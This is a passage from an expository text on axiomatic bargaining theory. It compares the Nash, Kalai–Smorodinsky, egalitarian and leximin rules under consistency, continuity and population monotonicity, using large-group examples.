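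Driesen drops anonymity and lets the parties' gains rise at different speeds. If party 1 has twice the weight of each other party in Roth's example, the first round ends when party 1 has 2/3 and each of the others has 1/3. Parties 3 to n then rise to 1 as before. The weights can represent unequal bargaining positions, which Driesen considers natural in real negotiations. He characterises this family of rules by replacing anonymity with two conditions. Every party must gain something, and if two parties renegotiate between themselves after their ideal gains have shrunk in the same proportion, they must arrive at the same shares as before.

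A related two-party result partly holds for larger groups. The equal-loss rule leaves every party the same distance below its ideal gain. In *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, Rachmilevitch (2011) requires that each party get at least the smaller of its egalitarian and equal-loss gains, and proves that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only scale-invariant rule that guarantees this for two parties. The paper also states, without an example, that no scale-invariant rule does so for three or more parties, but this is wrong whenever an equal-loss outcome exists. Suppose the egalitarian rule gives every party e, and the equal-loss rule leaves every party ℓ short of its ideal gain. A lottery that selects the egalitarian outcome with probability ℓ/(e + ℓ), and the equal-loss outcome otherwise, gives each party the fraction e/(e + ℓ) of its ideal gain. This average is at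 least the smaller of the party's two gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party at least as much as the lottery, so it meets the requirement. It is not the only scale-invariant rule that does, however, because Imai's rule gives every party at least as much as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

### The price is continuity

A tiny change in the feasible set can greatly change the leximin outcome. In Lensberg's box, leximin picks the corner, (1, 2, 3). If the box is rounded slightly so that its surface has no flat parts, party 1 can always gain a little more if the others give up enough. Leximin requires them to do so as long as party 1 has the smallest gain, so it picks the point where all three gains are equal. As the rounding becomes slighter, this point approaches (1, 1, 1) rather than (1, 2, 3). Lensberg remarks that this might make anyone using leximin in a cost-benefit analysis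 worry about the quality of their data.

Imai's rule has the same defect. In Roth's example with a million parties, adding a third option that gives everyone 0.5 changes nothing, and the outcome remains (1/2, 1/2, 1, …, 1). But if the third option gives everyone 0.501, both leximin and Imai's rule select it with certainty, because it raises the smallest gain. Parties 1 and 2 gain 0.001 each, while the other 999,998 fall from 1 to 0.501. An error of 0.001 in estimating two parties' utilities could therefore reduce everyone else's gain by almost half.

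The outcome of the original Kalai–Smorodinsky rule barely changes, from 0.5 for everyone to 0.501, but only because the earlier outcome already excluded the gains that the other parties stand to lose. The Nash outcome does not change, because a small chance of the third option would raise the gains of parties 1 and 2 by far too little to make up for what the others would lose.

### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules as one family

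*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) modifies Nash's contraction independence axiom to obtain a new class of rules. It cites Thomson's objection that if the options removed were mainly good for one party, the compromise may reasonably move against that party. In *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, Nakamura (2025) keeps the axiom only for cases where all parties have equal ideal gains both before and after the options are removed. Together with scale invariance, this covers any removal that leaves the ratios between ideal gains unchanged. Both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules satisfy this weaker axiom.

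Nakamura allows a rule to return several outcomes, and does not assume that lotteries are available. The weaker axiom, together with scale invariance, anonymity, continuity and a mild efficiency condition, leads to a broad family of rules. Two further axioms narrow it to a simple form. Take a closed, convex set W of weights, in which every list (w₁, …, wₙ) adds up to 1 and which treats the parties alike. Judge each outcome by the smallest value of

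(g₁/a₁)^w₁ × (g₂/a₂)^w₂ × … × (gₙ/aₙ)^wₙ

that any weights in W produce, and choose the outcome for which this smallest value is largest. If W contains only the equal weights 1/n, this is the Nash rule. If W contains all possible weights, the smallest value comes from putting all the weight on the party with the lowest fraction of its ideal gain, which gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

Many rules lie between the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash rules. If no party may have a weight above 1/k, for some whole number k, the smallest value is the geometric mean of the k lowest fractions. Setting k = 1 gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and k = n gives the Nash rule. With a million parties, k = 1,000 would make the outcome depend on the thousand who do worst relative to their ideal gains. In Roth's example, every rule with k of at least 3 selects (1/2, 1/2, 1, …, 1), and still selects it when the option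 worth 0.501 is added.

The efficiency condition requires only that at least one of the chosen outcomes be Pareto optimal. In Roth's example, Nakamura's version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule returns every outcome in which the lowest fraction is 1/2, from 1/2 for everyone to (1/2, 1/2, 1, …, 1). This avoids both the forced waste and the discontinuity, but someone still has to choose among the outcomes. Imai's rule always selects an efficient one, and Nakamura shows that its counterpart in this setting satisfies every axiom of the broad family except continuity. Keeping contraction independence in full and instead weakening scale invariance to cover only a common change of units for everyone gives a parallel family, which contains the Nash, egalitarian and utilitarian rules.

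Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, also starts from a weakened independence axiom but reaches a different rule. An arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people would toss a coin under either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Peitler objects that someone who maximises expected utility cannot strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible results. He adds two axioms that express this view of lotteries and derives relative utilitarianism, which maximises the sum g₁/a₁ + … + gₙ/aₙ for any number of parties. This rule wastes nothing, but many people consider the coin toss fairer. Peitler replies that the toss appeals to people because of things the model leaves out, such as the value they place on a public procedure. The disagreement matters more as groups grow. In the two-camp example, relative utilitarianism gives the same result as the utilitarian rule, so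 the larger camp wins outright even if it has only one more member.

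## What happens when parties leave with their agreed shares

Some parties to a large agreement usually receive their shares before others do. Lensberg gives the example of a bricklayer, a carpenter and a painter who build a house for a fixed sum and let an arbitrator divide it. The bricklayer works first, collects his share and leaves. If the carpenter then demanded a larger part of what remains, the painter would be surprised to see the arbitrator agree, since nothing has changed except that the bricklayer has his money. A rule is consistent if it never changes the remaining parties' shares when others leave with their agreed shares.

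Suppose a bargaining rule selects the gains x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is party i's utility gain over disagreement. When some parties leave, the others face a reduced problem, which contains every combination of gains they can reach while each departed party j still gets xⱼ. The rule is consistent if, no matter who leaves, it gives every remaining party the same gain in the reduced problem as before. Serrano and Shimomura, in *Beyond Nash Bargaining Theory*, compare such a rule to a court. If one of three parties accepts the ruling and the other two appeal, the court confirms what it gave those two.

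The Nash rule is consistent because it maximizes the product of all the parties' gains. When some parties leave with their agreed shares, their gains are fixed, so the shares agreed for the others must still maximize the product of the remaining gains.

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the remaining parties' shares can change when one party leaves with its agreed share. In Roth's three-party example, the mixtures of (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), the rule gives everyone 1/2. If party 1 leaves with 1/2, party 2 can still get at most 1/2, but party 3 can get up to 1 without reducing party 2's gain. The rule now gives both parties these maximum gains, so their outcome changes from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/2, 1). The egalitarian rule leaves the remaining shares unchanged in this example, but not in Lensberg's box with its corner at (1, 2, 3), where the other two parties each rise from 1 to 2 after party 1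 leaves with 1.

Consistency can also fail when the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule wastes nothing. Suppose a million parties divide a million units of money. Half of them value every unit equally, and the other half have no use for more than one unit. The ideal gain is a million for each party of the first kind and one for each party of the second, so the rule gives them about 2 units and 0.000002 units respectively. Now suppose everyone leaves with their agreed shares except one party of each kind. The remaining two have 2 units to divide and ideal gains of 2 and 1, so the rule gives them 4/3 and 2/3. The party of the second kind now gets over 300,000 times as much as before, although the others took only what had been agreed. Imai's efficient version of the rule gives the same results here, so it is not consistent either. The Nash rule gives each party one unit before and after the others leave.

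### From pairs to the whole group

John Harsanyi introduced the idea in 1959 as a way to reduce bargaining among many parties to bargaining between two. Suppose everyone knows how any two parties would settle a dispute. If parties 1 and 2, with everyone else's gains held fixed, would settle on more for party 1 than a proposed agreement gives, party 1 will reject the proposal and demand the difference from party 2. So a proposal is stable only if no pair would want to redistribute gains between themselves. Harsanyi proved that if pairs settle by the two-party Nash rule, and the rule for larger groups is continuous, then the rule for larger groups must also be the Nash rule.

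The reason is simplest when the frontier of the feasible set is smooth. As Serrano and Shimomura point out, at the two-party Nash outcome a small percentage cut in one party's gain allows an equal percentage increase in the other's. If this holds for every pair, no small feasible change can make the percentage changes in all the parties' gains add up to more than zero. That sum is the change in the logarithm of the Nash product, so no small change raises the product. Because the feasible set is convex, no large change does either.

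Lensberg dropped the assumption that pairs use the Nash rule. He proved that the Nash rule is the only one that satisfies Pareto optimality, anonymity, scale invariance and consistency. These are Nash's axioms, except that anonymity replaces the slightly weaker symmetry axiom and consistency replaces contraction independence.

Lensberg's proof adds parties to a two-party problem S to make it symmetric, then returns to S by letting the added parties leave with their agreed shares. Nash's proof also enlarges S, but keeps the same two parties.

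Choose units in which the Nash outcome of S is (1, 1). As in Nash's proof, the gains in any outcome in S add up to at most 2. Suppose for now that the frontier of S follows the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 for a short distance on each side of (1, 1), so the two parties can transfer up to δ of utility one for one. Add parties until there are n, and seat them in a circle. For every pair of neighbours, take the outcomes in which those two get a pair of gains in S and everyone else gets 1. Let T consist of all mixtures of these outcomes, with free disposal.

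T is the same for every party, so anonymity requires equal gains. No outcome in T has gains that add up to more than n, so by Pareto optimality everyone gets 1. Now suppose all but the original two parties leave with 1 each. The remaining two might be able to reach outcomes outside S, because a mixture of outcomes in T can transfer utility around the circle from one of them to the other. But each of the n − 1 other neighbouring pairs has to pass on the same amount, which limits it to 1/(n − 1). Once n is large enough that 1/(n − 1) ≤ δ, S contains every outcome the two can reach. The reduced problem is then S, so consistency requires the rule to choose (1, 1) in S.

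If the straight stretch extends only a millionth on each side, this argument needs about a million extra parties. Thomson (2020) notes in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity* that the number of extra parties grows without limit as the stretch shrinks to zero. Lensberg handles frontiers with no straight stretch, and groups of more than two, by adding one more party and using consistency again.

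To get Pareto optimality, we then only need to assume that a party bargaining alone gets the most it can. Suppose party i could gain from some outcome without making the others worse off. If all the others left with their agreed shares, party i would be alone and would have to get more than before. But consistency requires its share to stay the same.

### What happens to contraction independence

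The theorem's main attraction was that it replaced contraction independence with consistency. Thomson (2022) recalls in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that Nash himself had misgivings about contraction independence, and that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa criticised it in 1957. Lensberg finds consistency more appealing because it rests on what an individual party would accept, whereas contraction independence treats the group as if it were a single person choosing the best option. *Stability and the Nash solution* (1989) states that the two axioms play very similar roles but have quite different normative meanings.

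However, accepting consistency commits one to more than this suggests. Lensberg also proves that every rule that is Pareto optimal, continuous and consistent satisfies contraction independence. Suppose such a rule chooses y from S, and S′ is a smaller set that still contains y and has the same frontier near it. Add a party who can have almost 1 whatever the others choose from S, but can have the full 1 only if they stay within S′. If the difference between "almost 1" and 1 is tiny, continuity keeps the others' gains close to y. Near y the new party's last bit of utility costs them nothing, so Pareto optimality gives it the full 1. When it leaves, the others face S′, so the rule's choice from S′ must be close to y. The difference can be as small as we like, so the choice must be y itself. (A limiting argument covers the sets whose frontiers differ near y.)

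Anyone who thinks the compromise should change when options that mainly benefit one party are removed must therefore give up consistency, continuity or Pareto optimality.

### A sum of one function per party

Lensberg's broader theorem drops anonymity and scale invariance and requires consistency only for pairs. If at least three parties could take part, every rule that is Pareto optimal, continuous and consistent for pairs maximises a sum

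f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each function fᵢ is increasing and depends only on party i's own gain. Conversely, every such sum defines a rule with these properties, provided its level curves are strictly convex, so that it has a single best point in every problem.

The proof borrows from the theory of consumer demand, with parties in place of goods. Consider the rate at which the rule trades a little of party i's gain against party j's. By consistency, everyone else could leave without changing this rate, so it depends only on xᵢ and xⱼ. Call it M(xᵢ, xⱼ). Trading through a third party k must give the same result as trading directly, so

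M(xᵢ, xⱼ) = M(xᵢ, xₖ) × M(xₖ, xⱼ).

Holding xₖ fixed splits the rate into one factor that depends only on xᵢ and another that depends only on xⱼ. Integrating the factors gives the functions f. (The rate may not exist at every point, and much of Lensberg's proof consists of showing that the exceptions do not matter.)

This theorem permits some very unequal rules. In one of Lensberg's examples, f₁ is the exponential function and f₂ is half the logarithm. If the parties can reach any gains within a quarter circle of radius 1, the rule gives party 1 about 0.90 and party 2 about 0.43. If the radius grows to 10, party 1 gets almost 10 and party 2 only about 0.015. Lensberg calls party 1 an eventual dictator. Even an outright dictatorship, which gives party 1 the most it can get, then party 2 the most that remains, and so on, satisfies Pareto optimality, scale invariance and consistency. Of the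 axioms in the theorem about the Nash rule, it violates only anonymity.

Symmetry makes all the functions the same. Homogeneity, which requires the outcome to double if every feasible gain doubles, excludes eventual dictators. Together they leave a family with a single parameter r, any number below 1. The rule maximises

x₁ʳ/r + x₂ʳ/r + … + xₙʳ/r,

with log xᵢ in place of xᵢʳ/r when r = 0, which gives the Nash rule. As r approaches 1, the sum becomes the utilitarian total. As r falls without limit, the lowest gains count for more and more, and the outcome approaches leximin. Except at r = 0, these rules depend on the units in which utilities are measured.

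With few parties, the exact value of r may seem unimportant. In the two-camp example, where k parties favour A and n − k favour B, the rule sets the odds of A against B at (k/(n − k)) to the power 1/(1 − r). This gives the lone supporter of B the following chances.

| Value of r | Chance of B, 2 against 1 | Chance of B, 999,999 against 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.000000000001 |
| 0 (Nash) | 0.33 | 0.000001 |
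| −1 | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| −5 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Limit as r falls (leximin) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With three parties, all these chances lie between 0.20 and 0.50. With a million parties, they differ by a factor of 500 billion. For any fixed r, the lone party's chance falls towards zero as the other camp grows. Only the limiting rule avoids this.

Lensberg also replaces scale invariance in his first theorem with the narrow monotonicity condition that Imai used. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with Pareto optimality, anonymity and consistency. The condition rules out any trade-off in which a large enough benefit to some parties justifies a loss to a party that is worse off. Leximin is a limit of the family of sums but not a member of it, because it is not continuous.

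The choice between the Nash rule and leximin thus depends on whether the parties' utilities are comparable. Lensberg cites bargaining experiments by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, among others, in which people systematically violated scale invariance when they had full information about the stakes. These results give reason to doubt that scale invariance describes behaviour, but they do not show how to compare the utilities of a million people.

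### Settling a large bargain in parts

Lensberg's practical interest was in public services. Electricity companies, universities and airlines each serve some of the population, and each could be told to share costs and benefits fairly among its own clients. If the rule is not consistent, an allocation that is fair for society as a whole may look unfair to one of these bodies, which would then move away from it. By the broader theorem, a continuous and efficient rule avoids this only if it maximises a sum of functions, one for each party. Each body can then maximise the part of the sum that covers its own clients without knowing anything about other bodies' clients.

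Consistency does not guarantee that Nash divisions made locally combine into the Nash division for everyone. Suppose two towns of 1,000 people share 2,000 units of money, and everyone's utility is proportional to the amount received. The Nash rule gives each person one unit. But if the first town starts with 1,500 units and the second with 500, and each applies the Nash rule internally, people get 1.5 units each in the first town and 0.5 in the second. Each division is correct within its town, so finding the error requires comparing the towns. This takes only one number from each, the rate at which an extra unit of money raises the sum of the logarithms of utility. That rate is 1/1.5, or 0.67, in the first town and 1/0.5, or 2, in the second, so money should move to the second until the rates are equal.

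Checking a proposed agreement can take similarly little work. A million parties form about 500 billion pairs, but where the frontier is smooth, 999,999 comparisons are enough, one between a reference party and each of the others. If each other party can trade 1% of its gain for 1% of the reference party's, any two of them can also trade at that rate.

These methods work much less well when everyone must live with the same decision. Suppose each of the two camps has at least two people, and everyone leaves except one supporter of A and one supporter of B. The departed supporters of A must still get p and the departed supporters of B must still get 1 − p, so the remaining two can only choose the same lottery again. Every p therefore passes the test for every pair, whether or not it is the Nash outcome. Similarly, if a safety specification bound a large population uniformly, then once a varied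 group had accepted it and left with fixed utilities, the others could change little or nothing. Settling in parts is more promising for divisible matters, such as a compensation fund, or for clauses that affect only a few institutions.

Serrano and Shimomura call the property missing here converse consistency. It requires that an outcome acceptable to every pair be the one the rule selects. The Nash rule satisfies it when frontiers are smooth, but not in general. Thomson's counterexample has the same form as the two-camp case with two supporters of A and one of B. In the two-camp case, the Nash rule sets p at 2/3, but every p from 1/2 up to almost 1 is acceptable to every pair.

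### When the number of possible parties is limited

Lensberg's first proof may need any number of extra parties, but real populations are finite. Lensberg showed that the theorem, as stated, does not hold for a finite population. If there is a largest possible group, there is no larger problem from which consistency could restrict what the rule does in that group.

The two camps illustrate this too. Suppose n is the largest possible number of parties, with n − 1 supporting A and one supporting B. If one supporter of A leaves with a gain of p, the others must keep the probability of A at p or higher. Without that limit, the Nash rule would choose a probability of (n − 2)/(n − 1) for the remaining n − 1 parties, so if p is at least that high, they keep p. If more supporters of A leave, the requirement on p is weaker, and if the supporter of B leaves, the others want p to be as high as possible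 anyway. A rule could therefore choose any p from (n − 2)/(n − 1) up to almost 1 in this problem and its rescaled versions, follow the Nash rule everywhere else, and still satisfy all four axioms.

With three possible parties, the lone supporter of B could then get anything up to 1/2 instead of the Nash share of 1/3. With a million, it could get at most 1/999,999 instead of 1/1,000,000, and it could get far less.

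Such a rule must be discontinuous, because slightly different problems would still have outcomes close to the Nash outcome. Lensberg therefore requires continuity, which again makes the Nash rule the only one possible, as long as at least three parties could take part. Consistency then needs to hold only for pairs. Thomson shows that a weaker form of continuity, which he considers a better conceptual match for consistency, gives the same result. The theorem needs at least three parties because when one of two leaves, the other has nobody left to bargain with. The result therefore applies to any number of parties from three up, without assuming an unlimited supply of others.

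### Whether those who leave really give up their veto

In the reduced problem, the departed parties no longer have a veto, and they keep their gains even if the others fail to agree. This fits the bricklayer, who has finished the work and been paid, but not a joint venture that earns nothing unless all the partners keep cooperating. If two partners reopen their part of the deal and can't agree, the partners who had accepted their shares lose them too. Those partners therefore have good reason to stay in the negotiations, and a change that leaves their shares intact may still need their consent.

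A safety specification is often more like the joint venture, because a hospital that accepts a limit on risk benefits only while the specification remains in force, and it may be able to withdraw later. Consistency is still a reasonable demand on an arbitrator, since it prevents the recommendation from depending on which part of the group asks for a review. It is much less convincing as a prediction of what the parties would do.

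The reduced problem also changes what counts as a party's ideal gain. A defender of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can reply that the departure of others should not change the standard for judging what the remaining parties deserve. Driesen's weaker condition on pairs who renegotiate fits this view. *A reduced game property for the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian bargaining solutions* (Peters, Tijs and Zarzuelo, 1994) gives those two rules a reduced-problem property of their own. Lensberg's theorems therefore support the Nash rule and leximin only for those who accept that the remaining parties need to take nothing from the original bargain except the departed parties' gains.

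## What happens when parties join

New parties sometimes join a bargain after the original ones have worked out what each would get. If the newcomers bring no new opportunities, the group must meet their claims from what it already had. Population monotonicity requires that no original party gains when this happens.

To state it exactly, let P be the original group and Q a larger group that contains it. Set everyone's disagreement utility to 0 and leave out all outcomes in which anyone falls below that. If T is the set of gains that Q can reach, the original problem S is what remains of T when we delete the newcomers' entries from every list. With free disposal, S is also the part of T in which every newcomer gets exactly 0. For two original parties and one newcomer, T is a solid and S is its floor. A rule F is population monotone if, whenever S and T are related in this way,

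Fᵢ(S) ≥ Fᵢ(T) for every party i in P.

Driesen (2016), in *Truncated Leximin solutions*, motivates the condition by considering parties that leave instead of parties that join. If some parties give up all their claims and leave with nothing, no rational party that stays will accept less than before. Under consistency, by contrast, those who leave take their agreed gains with them. In his 1985 survey, *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a variable population*, Thomson concedes that newcomers may bring resources or change what the others can do. He studies fixed opportunities because the standard problem behind this work is how to divide a bundle of goods fairly.

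### Why an ally helps under the Nash rule

The Nash rule is not population monotone. In the two-camp example, one supporter of A and one supporter of B each gain 1/2. When a second supporter of A arrives, the first one's gain rises to 2/3 and the B supporter's falls to 1/3. The original two have the same opportunities as before, since they could still hold any lottery between A and B and cut the newcomer's gain to 0.

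The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules leave both original parties at 1/2. More generally, these rules fix the proportions between the original parties' gains, which newcomers do not alter because the original parties' ideal gains stay the same. Adding parties can only reduce the level that everyone reaches. *A generalization of the Egalitarian and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* (2018) characterises a family of rules between these two that behave the same way. In this family, the ratio between two parties' gains is a fixed power of the ratio between their ideal gains, with a power of 0 for the egalitarian rule and 1 for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

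### Thomson's two theorems

In *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983), Thomson proved that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only one that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, anonymity, scale invariance, continuity and population monotonicity.

For two parties, the proof needs only one newcomer. Choose units in which both ideal gains in S are 1, and suppose the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party x, which is at least 1/2. Seat the three parties in a circle. Let T consist of all mixtures of S, a copy of S for each of the other two pairs of neighbours, and the outcome (x, x, x), with free disposal. Moving everyone round by one seat leaves T unchanged, so anonymity requires equal gains. In S and its copies, one party gets nothing, another gets at most x and the third gets at most 1. The total is at most 1 + x, which is no more than 3x, so no outcome in T gives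 everyone more than x. Weak Pareto optimality therefore requires (x, x, x). The part of T in which the newcomer gets 0 is S, so by population monotonicity the original two must each get at least x in S. Neither can get more, because (x, x) is Pareto optimal for two parties.

The same argument works for n parties if any two copies of S share at most one party. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome may then be wasteful, and continuity prevents the rule from giving someone more. Meeting this condition takes at least n(n − 1) + 1 parties in all, which is seven for a group of three and about a trillion for a group of a million. If only a million parties could exist, this argument would determine the rule for groups of up to about a thousand.

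Thomson (1983), in *Problems of fair division and the Egalitarian solution*, similarly showed that the egalitarian rule is the only one that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, contraction independence, continuity and population monotonicity, according to Driesen's restatement of the theorem.

Suppose the egalitarian rule gives everyone x in S, and newcomers join until the number of parties times x is at least the largest total gain in S. In the set of all lists of gains whose total is at most the number of parties times x, symmetry and weak Pareto optimality give everyone x. By contraction independence, everyone also gets x when this set is reduced to S, the outcome that gives everyone x, and their mixtures, again with free disposal. Population monotonicity then gives each of the original parties at least x in S. Continuity again deals with the cases where someone could get more.

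Together, the two theorems imply that no rule with the basic properties can satisfy scale invariance, contraction independence and population monotonicity, although any two of these are compatible. Of the three, the Nash rule lacks only population monotonicity, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lacks only contraction independence, and the egalitarian rule lacks only scale invariance.

### Full Pareto optimality is impossible

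Thomson's abstract lists "Pareto-optimality" among the axioms for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. This must be the weak form, because the rule violates the full form in Roth's three-party example. Roth's impossibility theorem requires the full form, so the two results do not conflict.

No rule can be symmetric, Pareto-optimal and population monotonic, even if it need not be scale invariant or continuous. Suppose there is one unit of electricity and one of water. Party 1 needs both in equal amounts, party 2 needs only electricity, and each party's gain is the amount it can use. A symmetric and Pareto-optimal rule gives each of them 1/2. Two parties who need only water then arrive. If party 2 were absent, the other three would split the water equally and get 1/3 each. Under population monotonicity, party 1 can therefore get at most 1/3 and party 2 at most 1/2 when all four are present. This leaves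 at least a sixth of the electricity unused, although party 2 could use it without reducing anyone else's gain, so the outcome is not Pareto-optimal.

If a million water users arrive instead of two, any symmetric, population-monotone rule gives party 1 at most about a millionth and leaves nearly half or more of the electricity unused. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, party 2 also gets only about a millionth, and nearly all of the electricity goes unused.

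Leximin and Imai's efficient version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule avoid the waste by giving up population monotonicity. With two newcomers, party 2 rises from 1/2 to 2/3 under both rules and to 3/4 under the Nash rule. Party 2 benefits because its rival for electricity now faces competition for water, and this does not seem to wrong anyone.

### Rules that waste more as groups grow

Negotiations without an arbitrator often end inefficiently, so we can also ask which rules remain if we drop even weak Pareto optimality. In *Truncated Egalitarian solutions*, Thomson (1984) answered this for the axioms of the egalitarian rule. Apart from some extra freedom when only two parties bargain, the remaining rules set a cap for each possible group and give every member the egalitarian gain or the cap, whichever is smaller.

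The cap can stay the same or fall as a group grows, but it cannot rise. When opportunities are plentiful, everyone gets the cap, so a higher cap for the larger group would let the original parties gain from new arrivals. The other axioms allow a cap of 2/n for n parties, under which two parties could get up to 1 each, but a million could get no more than 0.000002 each, even if all of them could have 1 at once.

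However, according to Driesen, it is easily ruled out by requiring that everyone gain something and that doubling all feasible gains double the outcome, which again leaves only the egalitarian rule. Driesen's own theorem concerns leximin, where dropping Pareto optimality also allows capped versions, but with the same cap for every group. The cap is the same because of consistency, which requires the last party to keep what it had if all the others leave with their shares. The cap for a party on its own therefore applies in groups of any size.

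Characterizations of the Nash rule depend much less on Pareto optimality. If we drop it from either Nash's axioms or Lensberg's, the only other rule that satisfies the remaining axioms is the one that always selects the disagreement point.

### How much an original party can lose

Population monotonicity does not limit how much the original parties can lose. Thomson and Lensberg (1983), in *Guarantee structures for problems of fair division*, compared rules by the smallest fraction of its earlier gain that an original party might be left with, whatever the newcomers want. Harless (2017), in *Wary of the worst*, reports that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule guarantees the largest fraction of any anonymous and weakly Pareto-optimal rule.

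When m newcomers join, the original parties are guaranteed to keep at least 1/(m + 1) of what they had. If gains are scaled so that every party's ideal gain is 1, and the original parties each had x, the enlarged group can hold a lottery that selects the old outcome with probability 1/(1 + mx) and each newcomer's favourite with probability x/(1 + mx). Everyone then gets at least x/(1 + mx), so the original parties keep at least 1/(1 + mx) of what they had. This fraction is lowest, at 1/(m + 1), when x = 1, that is, when the original parties had no conflict among themselves.

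For the Nash rule, choose units in which everyone gets 1 after the m newcomers have joined the n original parties. As in Nash's proof, no feasible outcome then has gains that add up to more than n + m. If the original parties' earlier gains were z₁, …, zₙ, these add up to at most n + m, so the average of the fractions 1/zᵢ that they keep is at least

n/(n + m).

One party can do worse than the average. Since (z₁, …, zₙ) was the Nash outcome of the original problem, in which everyone could also have had 1, the fractions 1/zᵢ add up to at most n. Combining the two limits gives the smallest fraction that any one party can keep:

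[n(m + 2) − √(nm(nm + 4n − 4))] / (2(n + m)).

This equals 1/(m + 1) with one original party and is lower with more. The Nash rule does better on the average, however, and Harless credits Thomson with proving that no other anonymous and weakly Pareto-optimal rule guarantees a higher average.

| Original parties | Newcomers | Kalai–Smorodinsky, any one party and average | Nash, any one party | Nash, average |
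|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 42% | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 50% | 38% | 99.9999% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 50% |

In a large group, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule protects each party slightly better against the worst case than the Nash rule does, but protects the group as a whole far less well. If a million supporters of A are joined by one supporter of B, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule cuts each A supporter's gain from 1 to 1/2, while the Nash rule cuts it to 0.999999. The egalitarian rule guarantees nothing, because a newcomer who can gain almost nothing limits everyone else to the same tiny gain.

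### Solidarity or numbers

*Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989), a chapter by Thomson and Lensberg, defends population monotonicity as a form of solidarity. If the newcomers' claims are as legitimate as anyone's, the whole group is responsible for accommodating them, and nobody should profit while others make sacrifices. The Nash rule violates this in the two-camp example, where B's supporter loses 1/6 and the first supporter of A gains 1/6. The loss was not needed to give the newcomer something, since the old lottery already gave it 1/2.

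The opposing argument is that a shared decision differs from a division of goods. A second supporter of A does not need a piece of what the first one had, and the fact that one more person wants A is another reason to choose it. Population monotonicity does not let this reason count. One supporter of A and one of B get 1/2 each, so neither camp may get more than 1/2 however many people join. With symmetry and weak Pareto optimality, the probability of A must then stay at exactly 1/2. Anyone who thinks that 999,999 people should have more influence than one over a decision that binds them all has to reject the axiom.

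The conflict largely disappears when the parties divide a single good, such as money, and each cares only about its own share. The Nash rule is population monotone here too, because every additional claimant makes the good scarcer for everyone. Harless notes that all seriously considered rules for dividing money among people with conflicting claims are population monotone. The case for solidarity therefore seems strong for a compensation fund or a limited supply of electricity, but much weaker for a single risk limit that applies to everybody.

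### Recruiting allies and splitting up

If a bargaining rule favours parties with more allies, it also rewards them for recruiting. Under the Nash rule, if k of n parties support A, a new party that supports A raises the probability of A from k/n to (k + 1)/(n + 1). The increase is 1/6 when one party faces another, but only about one in two million when 500,000 face 500,000. In a group that large, a single party has little reason to recruit, but an organisation that can bring in 100,000 supporters at once raises its side's chance from 50% to about 55%.

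A party can sometimes gain influence more easily by splitting into several parties than by recruiting others. A lone supporter of B who faces 999,999 supporters of A could raise B's chance from one in a million to one half by registering as 999,999 separate parties. The other camp can do the same, so the outcome may depend on who can register more parties. In negotiations over a safety specification, a hospital trust might register each of its hospitals, or a manufacturer each of its subsidiaries. A group can also do the opposite by appointing one negotiator and counting as a single party. A weighted Nash rule removes the incentive to split if the new parties must share the original party's weight, but someone then has to determine which parties belong together.

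Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, adding parties whose preferences match an existing party's does not change a shared decision. More generally, population monotonicity ensures that no party gains by recruiting another who leaves the original opportunities unchanged. A party can still collect several shares of a divisible good by posing as several parties. If n parties divide a sum of money and value it in proportion to the amount, one that poses as two gets 2/(n + 1) instead of 1/n under all three rules, which nearly doubles its share in a large group.

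The protection can also fail when a recruit's veto removes options. Suppose two parties choose among A, which gives them gains of (1, 0), B, which gives (0, 1), and a compromise, which gives (0.8, 0.5). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each about 0.62. Party 1 then brings in someone who gains 1 from A or the compromise but regards B as a disaster, and would reject any lottery with more than a negligible chance of it. Party 2's ideal gain falls from 1 to about 0.5, and the rule now gives party 1 about 0.83 and party 2 about 0.42. Party 1 couldn't benefit from this manoeuvre under the egalitarian rule, because removing options never raises any party's gain under that rule. Both original parties' gains would fall from about 0.62 to about 0.5.

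## The Nash product as a sum of logarithms

Taking the logarithm of the Nash product turns it into a sum,

log g₁ + log g₂ + … + log gₙ,

where gᵢ is party i's gain over disagreement. The sum makes it easier to see how the rule trades one party's gain against another's. The slope of log gᵢ is 1/gᵢ, so a small increase Δ in party i's gain adds about Δ/gᵢ to the total. The number 1/gᵢ is the party's marginal weight. A small benefit counts a thousand times as much for a party with a gain of 1 as for a party with a gain of 1,000. For larger changes only ratios matter, so doubling one party's gain exactly offsets halving another's.

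The sum also makes the Nash outcome easier to compute. Vazirani (2009) explains in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* that the rule maximises a concave function over a convex set. Standard algorithms can do this to any desired accuracy for any number of parties, as long as the feasibility limits are easy to check. If those limits are linear, two-party problems have solutions that are exact fractions, but three-party problems may not. For example, suppose option A gives three parties gains of 1, 0 and 2, and option B gives them 0, 1 and 1. If p is the probability of A, the Nash rule maximises log p + log(1 − p) + log(1 + p), which gives p = 1/√3, or about 0.577.

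### Proportional fairness

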